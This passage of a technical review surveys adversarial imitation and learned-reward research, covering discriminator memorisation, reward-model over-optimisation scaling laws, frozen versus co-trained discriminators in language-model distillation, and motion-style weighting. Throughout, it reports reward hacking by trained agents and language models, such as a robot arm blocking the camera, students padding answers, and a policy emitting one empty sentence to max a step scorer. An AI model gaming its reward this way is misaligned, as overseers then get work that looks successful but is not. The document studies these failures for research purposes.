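The usual remedy for memorisation is regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. Żołna and colleagues give two reasons why it may not help here. First, the discriminator must locate the target block to reward lifting it, and a network that can do this can also memorise where the other blocks are. Second, a spurious feature may be simpler than a useful one. The shade of a gripper, for example, is easier to detect than a firm grasp, so a penalty on complexity could make the discriminator rely on the shade even more. They tried spectral normalisation, a standard regularisation method, which helped slightly but still failed with the extra blocks.

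TRAIL instead uses two constraining sets, one of example frames and one of agent frames, chosen so that only spurious features distinguish them. Żołna and colleagues take the first ten frames of each episode, before the arm has done much. If G is the discriminator's usual training objective, the TRAIL discriminator maximises

G(examples, agent) − 1[accuracy ≥ 1/2] · G(early examples, early agent).

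The bracket equals 1 when the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly, and 0 otherwise. While it equals 1, the second term trains the discriminator to misclassify the early frames, which makes it unlearn the features that distinguish them. With the extra blocks, those features include the memorised positions.

Using 1 to 20 early frames worked well, and performance gradually declined with more. Frames of an arm moving at random worked about as well as early frames. But the constraint was not enough by itself, because TRAIL without data augmentation scored only 10 with the extra blocks. Early frames also can't reveal differences that appear only once the arm is moving, such as how smoothly a person steers it. A designer who suspects such a difference has to find other constraining sets.

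### Treating the agent's data as unlabelled

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) trace the same problem to the discriminator's training labels. GAIL trains the discriminator to give all agent behaviour a low score, even when the agent succeeds. Xu and Denil propose treating the demonstrations as successes and the agent's data as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures.

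Let η be the assumed share of successes in the agent's data. If the demonstrations are typical of all successes, the discriminator's loss on the agent's failures can be estimated by subtraction: take the loss on all agent data and subtract η times the loss that the demonstrations would have if they were labelled as failures. In the version that Xu and Denil recommend, the discriminator minimises

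η · E_example[−log D] + max(−β, E_agent[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_example[−log(1 − D)]),

where E is an average and β allows for chance variation between batches. The difference inside the maximum estimates the loss on failures, which can't really be negative. A large network can make the estimate negative by memorising the demonstrations. When the estimate falls below −β, the program takes a training step that raises it again.

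Xu and Denil set β to 0 in their imitation experiments. Because −log(1 − D) is also the agent's reward, the limit then requires the average reward on the agent's data to be at least roughly η times the average on the demonstrations. If the demonstrations average 2.3 and η is 0.5, the agent's data must average at least about 1.15, however easily a spurious feature separates the two. The loss does not determine which agent frames receive this reward. It goes to those the network most readily groups with the demonstrations, which are not guaranteed to be the successful ones.

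Xu and Denil compared this loss with GAIL on a simulated two-legged walker and two robot-arm tasks, lifting a banana and stacking a block. The examples came from trained policies, with 50 episodes each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. All the methods came close to the expert at walking. In lifting, GAIL learned nothing without data augmentation and made progress with it, while the new loss brought the agent close to the expert. In stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The new loss did much better, but the agent still fell short of the best possible performance.

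Tests on fixed sets of lifting episodes support their explanation. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator classified fewer and fewer held-out demonstrations as successes, though it still recognised those it had trained on. With the new loss, the discriminator recognised every demonstration in both sets. Both discriminators rejected a set of failed episodes. The new loss also did better when the irrelevant objects had a different shape in the agent's environment than in the demonstrations.

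The method's results depend on η, the assumed share of successes. In lifting, a low value made the discriminator classify everything as failure, a high value made it classify everything as success, and 0.5 worked best. The best value was 0.25 for walking and 0.7 for stacking. The true share of successes rises as the agent improves, but Xu and Denil kept η fixed. They chose it by trial and error, and this requires some way to measure success.

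They also used the same loss to protect a different kind of learned reward. They fitted a reward model to episodes labelled with the true reward, and trained a discriminator to recognise states like those in the labelled data. The agent received the model's reward only where D was above 0.5. Without this gate, the agents exploited the reward model. The walker held a walking pose without moving, and one arm dropped the banana but kept collecting reward because its gripper was out of the camera's view. Another arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects. The gate removed the reward in these cases, where the reward model was unreliable, and on the lifting task, the agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

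### Deceptive rewards

An agent can also get stuck on behaviour that does belong to the task. Ablett, Chan and Kelly (2021), in *Learning from Guided Play*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks, unstack and restack them, bring a block to a target, and insert one into a tight slot. Discriminator-Actor-Critic did worse than behavioural cloning on all four tasks. In a journal version, Ablett, Chan and Kelly (2023) attribute the failure to deceptive rewards, which the agent receives for reaching states that look like the expert's but don't lead to completing the task. In the stacking task, the arm learned to hover near the green block without first picking up the blue one. The expert also moves to the green block, but with the blue block in its gripper.

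A small example in which each episode lasts five moves illustrates the problem. The expert reaches the first block, grasps it, lifts it, carries it to the second block and stays there. The agent can also take a shortcut straight to the second block with an empty gripper. The true reward is 1 for each move spent at the second block and −5 for the shortcut. A perfect discriminator gives 1 for every move the expert made and −1 for any other. The table compares the agent's first three episodes with the expert's.

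| Episode | Moves | Discriminator return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Reach, grasp, lift, carry, stay | 5 | 1 |
| Agent's first | Shortcut, stay, stay, stay, stay | 3 | −1 |
| Agent's second | Reach, drop, reset, shortcut, stay | −1 | −4 |
| Agent's third | Reach, grasp, drop, reset, shortcut | −1 | −5 |

After these episodes, the agent's estimate of future reward is 0.49 for the shortcut and 0.13 for reaching the first block, so it keeps taking the shortcut. The expert's route actually earns the most here, unlike in the three-state loop described earlier, where the wrong route earned more. An agent that tried the expert's route once would discover this, but this agent gives up too early because its first attempts at the right behaviour end in a drop, which lowers its reward. Changing the reward formula may therefore not be enough. Discriminator-Actor-Critic did poorly both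 in the 2021 version, which used D as the reward, and in the 2023 version, which used log D − log(1 − D).

As a remedy, Ablett and colleagues propose making the agent also practise simpler skills, such as reaching, lifting and opening the gripper. Each skill has its own examples and its own discriminator. A scheduler switches between skills during an episode, and the agent learns the main task from all the resulting data. The agent matched the expert on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, bringing a block to a target, it fell slightly short and did about as well as behavioural cloning. The agent did worse when Ablett and colleagues kept the extra skills but removed the scheduler, so that it only attempted the main task. This supports the view that the failure came from too little exploration.

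A follow-up by Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024), *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, replaces full demonstrations with examples of finished tasks. Its main method uses a fixed reward instead of a trained discriminator, but the agent's estimates of future reward still sometimes rose above the value of a finished task. On the block tasks, its performance then declined as training continued. Penalising such estimates fixed this. An agent can thus overvalue unfinished work because of errors in its own estimates, even when the reward is correct. The resulting method also taught a real robot arm to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200.

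### Larger models and pretrained features

Most of these experiments used small networks trained from scratch. A larger or pretrained discriminator might recognise a grasp more reliably and depend less on the shade of a gripper. It might also detect subtler differences between people and robots, which would make the problem worse. Studies from 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence, mostly indirect, on both possibilities.

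Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, used a discriminator to train a 7-billion-parameter robot policy to put objects on a plate. Before this training, the policy succeeded in 26.2% of test episodes. When the discriminator received both states and actions, its accuracy approached 99.8% within a few training steps, but the policy's success rate stayed at 25.4%. Weakening the discriminator reduced its accuracy to between 70% and 80% and left the success rate at about 26%.

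In a later version, the discriminator received only the robot's joint positions, and success still did not improve until Zhu and Wang raised the policy's learning rate. Success then reached 68.8%, and 76.6% with more policy updates per batch. The early failures could therefore have had causes other than an uninformative discriminator. In a control run with random rewards, success during training briefly reached 42%, so a temporary rise is poor evidence that a discriminator is working. The study provides little evidence about large discriminators. Its policy was large, but its discriminator was a small network with eight inputs, none of which described the object or the plate.

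Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) ran a more direct test in *KlaskTron-IL*. They trained a GAIL agent to play Klask, a table game in which each player steers a magnetic peg to hit a ball into the opponent's goal, and then varied only the distance between peg and ball in the discriminator's input. The discriminator's output fell steadily as the distance grew, so it had learned to associate closeness to the ball with expert play. But the output fell only from 0.52 to 0.50, and the agent learned to sit passively near the centre. Sohm and colleagues warn against concluding that the weak signal caused the poor play. Their agent could move five times as fast as the expert and nearly always moved at its limit, so the discriminator may have relied on speed. However, the discriminator's accuracy was only 55–60%, which is low for a classifier with such an easy feature available.

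In language tasks, a large model can supply inputs to the discriminator. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) trained a simple discriminator on eight features of a chatbot's answers. The features were helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a model with 27 billion parameters, five topic proportions, and the answer's length. Despite having the quality scores, the discriminator gave a large positive weight to length, an easier feature, both for answers to adults and for answers to children. Because the features had names, the researchers could see this problem and remove length. In one set of runs with a frozen discriminator, removing it raised the trained model's win rate against the original model from 58.1% to 83.7%. The next section describes how retraining changed this result.

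Damani and colleagues build the discriminator on the same language model as the policy, but it still receives only the extracted features mentioned earlier. In story writing, a discriminator can rely on length, as a later section discusses. *Limitation Learning* (2025) applied GAIL to dialogue and found that the discriminator was generally good at separating expert sentences from the agent's, but gave high rewards to a few nonsensical inputs.

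Large models that judge preferences have a similar weakness. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined judges with 7 billion parameters that compare descriptions of emotions. Simple classifiers given only each description's length and which system wrote it did about as well as the trained judges. When style favoured the wrong answer, the judges chose that answer in 63–80% of pairs, which is worse than chance. Because these judges are preference models rather than discriminators, the result shows only that size does not prevent a model from relying on style.

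Work on robot policies suggests caution about pretrained vision. *What Matters, When?* (2026) cites evidence that large pretrained policies still react to irrelevant objects in view. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) found that freezing a pretrained image encoder cut a policy's success from 97.0% to 77.2%, about the same as training an encoder from scratch. The frozen features had lost much of the detail needed to choose actions. A discriminator built on such features might ignore a spurious difference, but it might also fail to detect whether the gripper is holding the block. *NIL* (2025) doesn't train a discriminator and instead rewards a robot for matching the motion in a video generated by a pretrained model.

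None of these studies varies only the discriminator's size or pretraining. The closest comparison is an older one by Żołna and colleagues, who gave a small discriminator fixed visual features from an untrained, random network. With early stopping, this version beat behavioural cloning on the task with extra blocks, whereas GAIL with a fully trained discriminator did not. The random features made the block positions harder to memorise, but the discriminator still learned some spurious features, and its agent scored clearly below TRAIL's.

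## Experiments comparing frozen and continually retrained scorers

A frozen scorer's flaws stay uncorrected, but retraining the scorer makes the reward less stable. Researchers have measured the damage from frozen scorers in most detail for preference reward models. Direct comparisons between a frozen and a co-trained discriminator are much rarer.

### A large reward model in place of the truth

Tracking over-optimisation throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true objective. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They then trained proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs.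 They optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score of the language model's answers.

The experiments used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. For both methods, the measure of how far the policy had moved was its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

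The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the change in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α mainly determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how much over-optimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails when d is very small.

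Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The table gives the peaks, with made-up coefficients as an example.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α / 2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / 4β | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| d at which the whole gain is lost | α / β | exp(α/β) |
| Example coefficients | α = 1, β = 0.2 | α = 0.6, β = 0.2 |
| Example peak | 1.25 at KL = 6.3 | 1.48 at KL = 55 |
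| Example gain lost | KL = 25 | KL = 403 |

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. A KL limit that suits one method can therefore be far too loose or too strict for the other.

Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a KL of 55 to 403 and doubles the best gold score to 3.0. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

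Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The paper attributes the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps.

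Their formula also gives a prediction for retraining. Suppose a designer collects fresh labels and trains a new proxy k times, at equal distances along the way. Each stage then covers a distance of d/k, and the total gain is

d(α − β log d + β log k).

In the example, using four stages instead of one would raise the gold score at d = 7.4 from 1.48 to 3.53. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that distances add across stages. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. The prediction also assumes new judgements of quality, which retraining a discriminator does not provide.

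### What later work changed

Some newer methods train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise, and that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fits them well. The researchers used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model. Correcting for answer length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

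Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could produce.

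This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), which increases by only 41% when the number of comparisons, M, goes from a thousand to a million. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) and log M fitted almost equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation. Growth in proportion to M fitted far worse, at 57.1%.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit in a simplified model where the gold scores of answers are independent and normally distributed. With a KL budget of K, the gain in gold score is at most

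σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores and p is the probability that an answer suits a given prompt. If p is 0.01 and M is 300,000, the limit stops rising at K = 8.7. Beyond that point, a larger budget gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy without raising the best gain it could achieve. A designer should therefore increase the KL budget only in line with log M. The model explains why the gain has a ceiling but not why the gold score falls afterwards, because the ideal proxy in their proof levels off instead.

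### A frozen and a co-trained discriminator compared

The most direct test of freezing comes from distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong, Chi and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. OpenAI gives users this model's answers but not its internal probabilities. The simplest approach is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. The paper's method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), also trains a discriminator to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and uses the discriminator's score as the student's reward.

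The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output that gives a score s, which can be any number. For each prompt, training minimises

−log σ(s(teacher's answer) − s(student's answer)),

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ). The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score the same and 0.13 when the teacher's scores 2 points higher. This is the Bradley–Terry formula from preference models, with the teacher's answer always recorded as the winner. On a 3-billion-parameter student, it worked better than the usual discriminator loss, which classifies each answer separately.

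The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and the discriminator gives each answer a single score, which is the student's reward. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Because each answer is scored only once, the student can't collect more reward just by writing more steps, as an agent with a survival bias can. If its answers keep getting longer, the discriminator must be scoring long answers higher.

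Training begins with a warm-up of one pass through the data, during which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers and the discriminator learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. Two passes of adversarial training follow.

For the frozen version, Ye and colleagues gave the student the same kind of warm-up, then paused its training while they trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and used it to train the student. After about 300 steps, the student was reward hacking, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, compared with an average of 329 for the teacher's answers on the main test set. With the co-trained discriminator, Ye and colleagues observed no reward hacking over what they call thousands of steps. The full run had about 2,400 steps, roughly 1,600 of them after the warm-up.

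A simple explanation for the difference is that retraining corrects for length. Once the student writes 1,300 tokens where the teacher writes 329, a discriminator can identify the student by length alone, so further training lowers the score of long answers. A frozen discriminator is never trained on those answers. However, the two discriminators also had different training histories, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

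### What the choice of checkpoints can hide

Ye and colleagues saved a copy of the student every 50 steps. For the main results, they chose the copy with the highest score from GPT-4o among those whose answer length was "within an acceptable range", which they do not define. This choice affects what readers can learn about drift from the main results, but not the comparison with the frozen discriminator, which follows the training runs themselves.

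Even after this selection, GAD's answers were longer than the teacher's. The table gives average lengths in tokens on the main test set, where the teacher's average was 329.

| Student | Before distillation | Fine-tuned on the teacher's answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 322 | 319 | 439 |
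| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 329 | 320 | 395 |

The GAD students' answers were 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's, while ordinary fine-tuning produced answers close to the teacher's length. On this test set, all five GAD students also wrote longer answers than they had before distillation, although Ye and colleagues say that GAD keeps the original model's length distribution. Answers may have been even longer at other points in training, because the selection excluded checkpoints with unacceptably long answers.

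The extra length could be mild over-optimisation that retraining corrects only weakly, since an answer of 439 tokens is much harder to identify by length than one of 1,300. It could also reflect better answers. GPT-4o rated the largest GAD student slightly above its teacher, at 52.1 against 51.7, but the rating criteria included "level of detail", which may favour longer answers. For almost every pairing of models, human raters preferred GAD in more than half of the comparisons and the alternative in fewer than 30%. Comparing answers of equal length would help separate the two explanations.

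### Forgetting old exploits

As in the earlier looping example, a co-trained discriminator can forget behaviour that the student has stopped producing. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, analyse this problem in GAD. They prove that the optimal score for an answer is

log(teacher's probability / probability among the student answers used for training),

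plus a constant for each prompt. This is the log density ratio from the earlier theory.

Suppose the teacher pads 1% of its answers with filler and the student pads 60%. The optimal score for a padded answer is then 5.0 points lower than for an unpadded one, so the student soon learns to stop. Once the student also pads only 1% of its answers, the two scores are equal. Padding a little more is then no longer penalized, and the discriminator has to learn the penalty again if padding returns.

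Ma and colleagues keep a pool of recent student answers, together with the prompts and the teacher's answers. They draw half of each discriminator training batch from this pool, while the student still learns only from its new answers. In the example, if 40% of the pooled answers contain padding, the optimal penalty remains 3.2 points after the student has stopped padding.

The pool also introduces a bias. A student that matches the teacher exactly should earn the same score for every answer, but with the pool it would still score higher by padding less than the teacher does. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the learned reward more accurate if it reduces random error more than it increases bias. They assume this condition and do not show that it holds in a real run.

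The comparison used students with 7 and 8 billion parameters and gave both versions of GAD the same amount of discriminator training. The pool raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the student and on which of three language models judged the answers. Scores were higher with the pool in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, but these are not independent tests because they share many of the same answers.

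In one pair of runs, Ma and colleagues also measured the discriminator's accuracy, or how often it preferred the teacher's answer to a new student answer. With the pool, accuracy varied less and fell below 50% once in 748 updates, compared with six times without it. Below 50%, the discriminator prefers the student's answer more often than the teacher's, so its reward is a poor guide to imitation.

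These results support the claim that old answers stabilise the discriminator, but they do not measure whether it can still detect old exploits. The pool holds 4,096 comparisons, enough for only 16 training steps. It could help against behaviour that disappears and returns quickly, but it would contain no examples of an exploit that returned after 100 steps. A direct test would continue training for a period without a known exploit, then measure the exploit's score.

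### When the discriminator is too strong

A discriminator can also become so good at recognising the student that its score stops being useful. In GAD, leaving out the student's warm-up lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 49.7. Ye and colleagues suggest that the discriminator could then tell the student from its teacher too easily at the start. Leaving out the discriminator's warm-up instead lowered the score more, to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 of ordinary fine-tuning, because the discriminator started too weak to give useful feedback.

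Using a larger discriminator didn't improve the student's score. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. For the 7-billion-parameter student, doubling the discriminator's size lowered the score from 50.8 to 50.5. Larger proxies did give better gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but those proxies learned from quality labels.

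A discriminator can be highly accurate and still provide a useful reward. In Ma and colleagues' runs, the discriminators scored the teacher's answer above the student's about 90% of the time on average, and the students still improved. Because training compares the student's eight answers with each other, a large gap between student and teacher has no direct effect on the update. The student can learn as long as its better answers score higher than its worse ones. But if the discriminator identifies the student by something all its answers share, the remaining differences between their scores may be mostly noise.

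### When a frozen discriminator works better

*Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that freezing the discriminator made learning faster and steadier, the opposite of GAD's result. In the main test, an agent moves a small window over a cluttered image that contains a handwritten digit. A classifier tries to name the digit from what the window has shown, and the agent's reward increases with the probability the classifier gives to the correct digit. The paper calls this classifier a discriminator, but it distinguishes between digits, not between examples and agent behaviour.

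The agent and the classifier normally learn together. At the start, the untrained classifier gives noisy rewards, so the agent doesn't learn where to look, and the classifier receives few useful images to learn from. To measure the effect of this noise, Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a frozen one from a finished training run. The agent learned faster and reached higher accuracy. They call this substitution "reward hacking", but their use of the term is unrelated to its usual meaning.

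The frozen classifier worked well because its score measured something close to the true objective. If it recognises the digit, the agent has looked in the right place. A discriminator trained to identify the source of an answer has no such link to success. Li and colleagues needed a completed run with a co-trained classifier to get the frozen one, so the substitution is useful for diagnosing the problem but does not reduce the computation needed for training.

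Li and colleagues propose a reward formula meant to reduce noise. It subtracts the probability of guessing correctly from the classifier's estimated probability and replaces negative values with zero. A logarithmic reward amplifies errors early in training, when probabilities are low. If the correct probability is 0.10 and the classifier estimates 0.05, the logarithmic reward is off by 0.69, whereas the same error of 0.05 at a probability of 0.90 changes it by only 0.06. Agents trained with the new formula learned fastest on digit recognition and on a task where a robot counts partly hidden objects. With the frozen classifier, all the formulas performed about equally well, which supports the view that the advantage came from reducing noise.

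### Frozen scorers of reasoning steps

Some reward models score each step of a solution to a maths problem instead of only the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on contest problems, using only the score from one of two such models as the reward. Both scorers were frozen, and neither was a discriminator trained on examples.

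With the first scorer, Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. Tiwari and colleagues then had the trained model's solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics, and the average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The original model's average was 0.246, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording. The other 57% survived the rewording, but this doesn't mean it reflected correct reasoning, since accuracy had hardly changed.

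With the second scorer, Qwen, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. This scorer checks for errors, and a solution's reward is the score of its worst step, so a solution that makes no mathematical claim has no error to lower its reward.

Neither run produced the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, because accuracy never rose much. The small model could solve very few of these problems, so training had few chances to reinforce correct reasoning, which also earned a high score. A stronger policy might have improved before it found an exploit. Tiwari and colleagues did not retrain either scorer during these runs, so their experiments do not show whether retraining would have prevented the exploits.

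### Collapse under a fixed teacher

If the teacher's probabilities are available, a student can learn from them without a discriminator. The student writes an answer, and the signal for each token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability),

given the text so far. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the signal is 1.10. This is the log density ratio that an optimal discriminator would estimate for that token, so errors in estimating the ratio cannot be the cause if training fails.

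Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* that on-policy distillation can fail badly. In one failure, a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student, and the student's answers grew until almost all of them hit the length limit. In a successful case, the student's accuracy on contest problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%.

| Model in the failed case | Correct | Average length in tokens | Hit the length limit | Severe repetition |
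|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The teacher almost never wrote such answers itself, but its probabilities favoured them. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by their average signal. In the failed case, the highest-ranked answers were unusually long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. In the successful case, they were shorter and more often correct.

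This is probably because the signal scores each token given all the text before it. Once a text has repeated itself several times, even a teacher that would not have started repeating gives another repetition a high probability. The signal does respond to the student's changing behaviour, because the student's probabilities update throughout training, but its value for a later token includes no penalty for having entered the loop. A discriminator that scores whole answers, as GAD's does, can learn that the teacher rarely writes answers that long.

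Cui and colleagues reduced the collapse without changing the teacher. In one version, they ignored answers that hit the length limit. This raised average accuracy on four contests from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about 10% of the answers still contributed to training by the end of the filtering. In another version, they started from a student that already had supervised fine-tuning and rarely wrote repetitive answers. The collapse never appeared, and accuracy reached 16.4%, partly because this student was better to begin with. Larger teachers, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, led to the same kind of failure when the student had no supervised fine-tuning.

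A designer who can recognise an exploit, such as answers that never finish, can therefore stop rewarding it without retraining the scorer. Retraining is more useful for exploits that nobody has anticipated.

### Discriminators for image generation

*FAIL* (2026) applies adversarial imitation to image generators that turn random noise into a picture through a series of small steps. The generator can be trained either by passing the discriminator's gradient back through those steps or by reinforcement learning with the discriminator's score as the reward.

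Promptfoo's *Reward Hacking Via Adversarial Imitation*, an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, summarises the failures the paper reports. When the generator FLUX.1-dev was trained against HPSv3, a fixed scorer of image quality, it reached a high score of 12.94, but its images had garish colours and unnatural fine-grained noise. It scored 66.86 on UniGen, a separate measure.

A discriminator built on the vision model DINOv3b had the lowest UniGen score of the designs compared, 65.25. It was trained adversarially, so the result is not evidence against freezing a discriminator. DINOv3b doesn't process text, which makes it poorly suited to scoring whether a picture matches its prompt, and retraining can't correct errors that the discriminator has no information to detect. The entry recommends discriminators built on image generators or on models that process both pictures and text.

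Training stability also depended on how the generator used the score. Training collapsed after about 450 steps, despite high early rewards, when the generator used the score as an ordinary reward without enough regularisation, but remained stable for more than 2,000 steps when it followed the discriminator's gradient.

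## Experiments that vary the weight between rewards

A designer who adds a discriminator reward to a task reward must choose how much weight to give each. In the looping example earlier, the best behaviour changed abruptly once the discriminator's weight passed a threshold. To find such a threshold in a real system, researchers would need to train agents at several weights and measure task performance and style separately at each one. Robot papers rarely do this. Most report a single weight, which shows only that it worked well enough for that task. More informative evidence comes from experiments that switch the discriminator reward on or off, reduce it during training, or change the examples while the weight stays fixed.

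### How AMP scores style

In AMP, Peng and colleagues use a discriminator that outputs a raw score d, which can be any number, instead of a probability. Training pushes d towards 1 on the examples and towards −1 on the character's own behaviour by minimising

E_example[(d − 1)²] + E_agent[(d + 1)²] + (w/2) · E_example[‖∇d‖²].

The last term is a gradient penalty, which keeps the score from changing steeply around the examples, and w is 10. Peng and colleagues chose squared errors because the usual loss flattens out when the discriminator is confident, which can leave the policy with little to learn from. The style reward is

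max[0, 1 − 0.25(d − 1)²].

Without the penalty, the optimal score is 2D* − 1, where D* is the optimal probability from the earlier theory. The style reward is then 1 − (1 − D*)², which is 0.19 at D* = 0.1, 0.75 at D* = 0.5 and 0.99 at D* = 0.9. The reward falls again as the score d rises above 1, and reaches zero at d = 3, so a character gains nothing from a movement with an extreme score. But the reward is never negative, so it still has a survival bias. This bias helps on most of the tasks, because an episode ends when the character falls.

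Peng and colleagues tested parts of this design by removing them. Without the gradient penalty, performance varied widely during training and the final movements had visible flaws. Without joint velocities in the discriminator's input, a character that should have learned to roll sometimes held a fixed pose on the ground. Even the full system failed at a front flip, where the character shuffled forwards to avoid falling. The style reward was the only reward in all these tests, so they provide no evidence about how to weight it against a task reward.

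### Equal weights with limited examples

For every task, Peng and colleagues set the weights on the task reward and the style reward to 0.5 each. They also trained characters without the style reward, and these performed about as well on the tasks but moved much less naturally. This comparison covers only two weightings.

They also kept the weights fixed and changed the examples. In one task, a character had to move in a given direction at a target speed between 1 and 5 metres per second. Its task return, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.90 with examples of walking, jogging and running, 0.63 with running only and 0.46 with walking only. The character trained with only walking examples never ran, even when the target speed required it.

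The mixing weight determines when a character would earn more total reward by departing from its example motions. The task reward is exp(−0.25(v* − v)²), where v* is the target speed and v the actual speed. Suppose a character walks at 1 metre per second and matches its walking examples, which earns a style reward of 0.75. If it ran at the target speed, it would earn the full task reward of 1 but no style reward, assuming the discriminator can tell running from walking. The table gives the target speed above which running earns more, for task and style weights that sum to 1.

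| Style weight | Running earns more above |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9 m/s |
| 0.3 | 2.2 m/s |
| 0.4 | 2.7 m/s |
| 0.5 | 3.4 m/s |
| 0.6 | never |

By this calculation, the character should have run at the highest target speeds. It may have kept walking because running earns more only after a large increase in speed. With a target of 5 metres per second, a character that speeds up gradually and loses its style reward earns less than a walker until it reaches about 4 metres per second. A weight can therefore trap an agent in a style even when another behaviour has a higher return.

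In a second test, a character had to walk in a given direction while holding its hand at a given height. The table shows its return on each half of the task.

| Examples | Walking return | Waving return |
|---|---|---|
| Waving only | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Walking only | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Both, in separate clips | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The task reward weighted both halves equally, yet the character given only walking examples mostly ignored the waving. Adding examples of waving fixed most of the problem without changing the style weight, although the first result alone could suggest that the weight was too high.

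### The same weight in different units

Later robot projects report weights close to those in AMP, but the numbers are not comparable.

| System | Task weight | Style weight | Range of style reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP's simulated characters | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Robot arm with a hammer | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 to 1 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 to 1 |
| Humanoid that walks, runs and gets up | not given | 0.5 | 0 to ∞ |

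*Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses one discriminator for walking and running and another for getting up, and switches between them when the humanoid's body tilts by more than about 37 degrees. The style reward is −log(1 − D). With a weight of 0.5, it adds 2.3 to the total reward at a step where D = 0.99, whereas the style reward in AMP adds at most 0.5 at the same weight.

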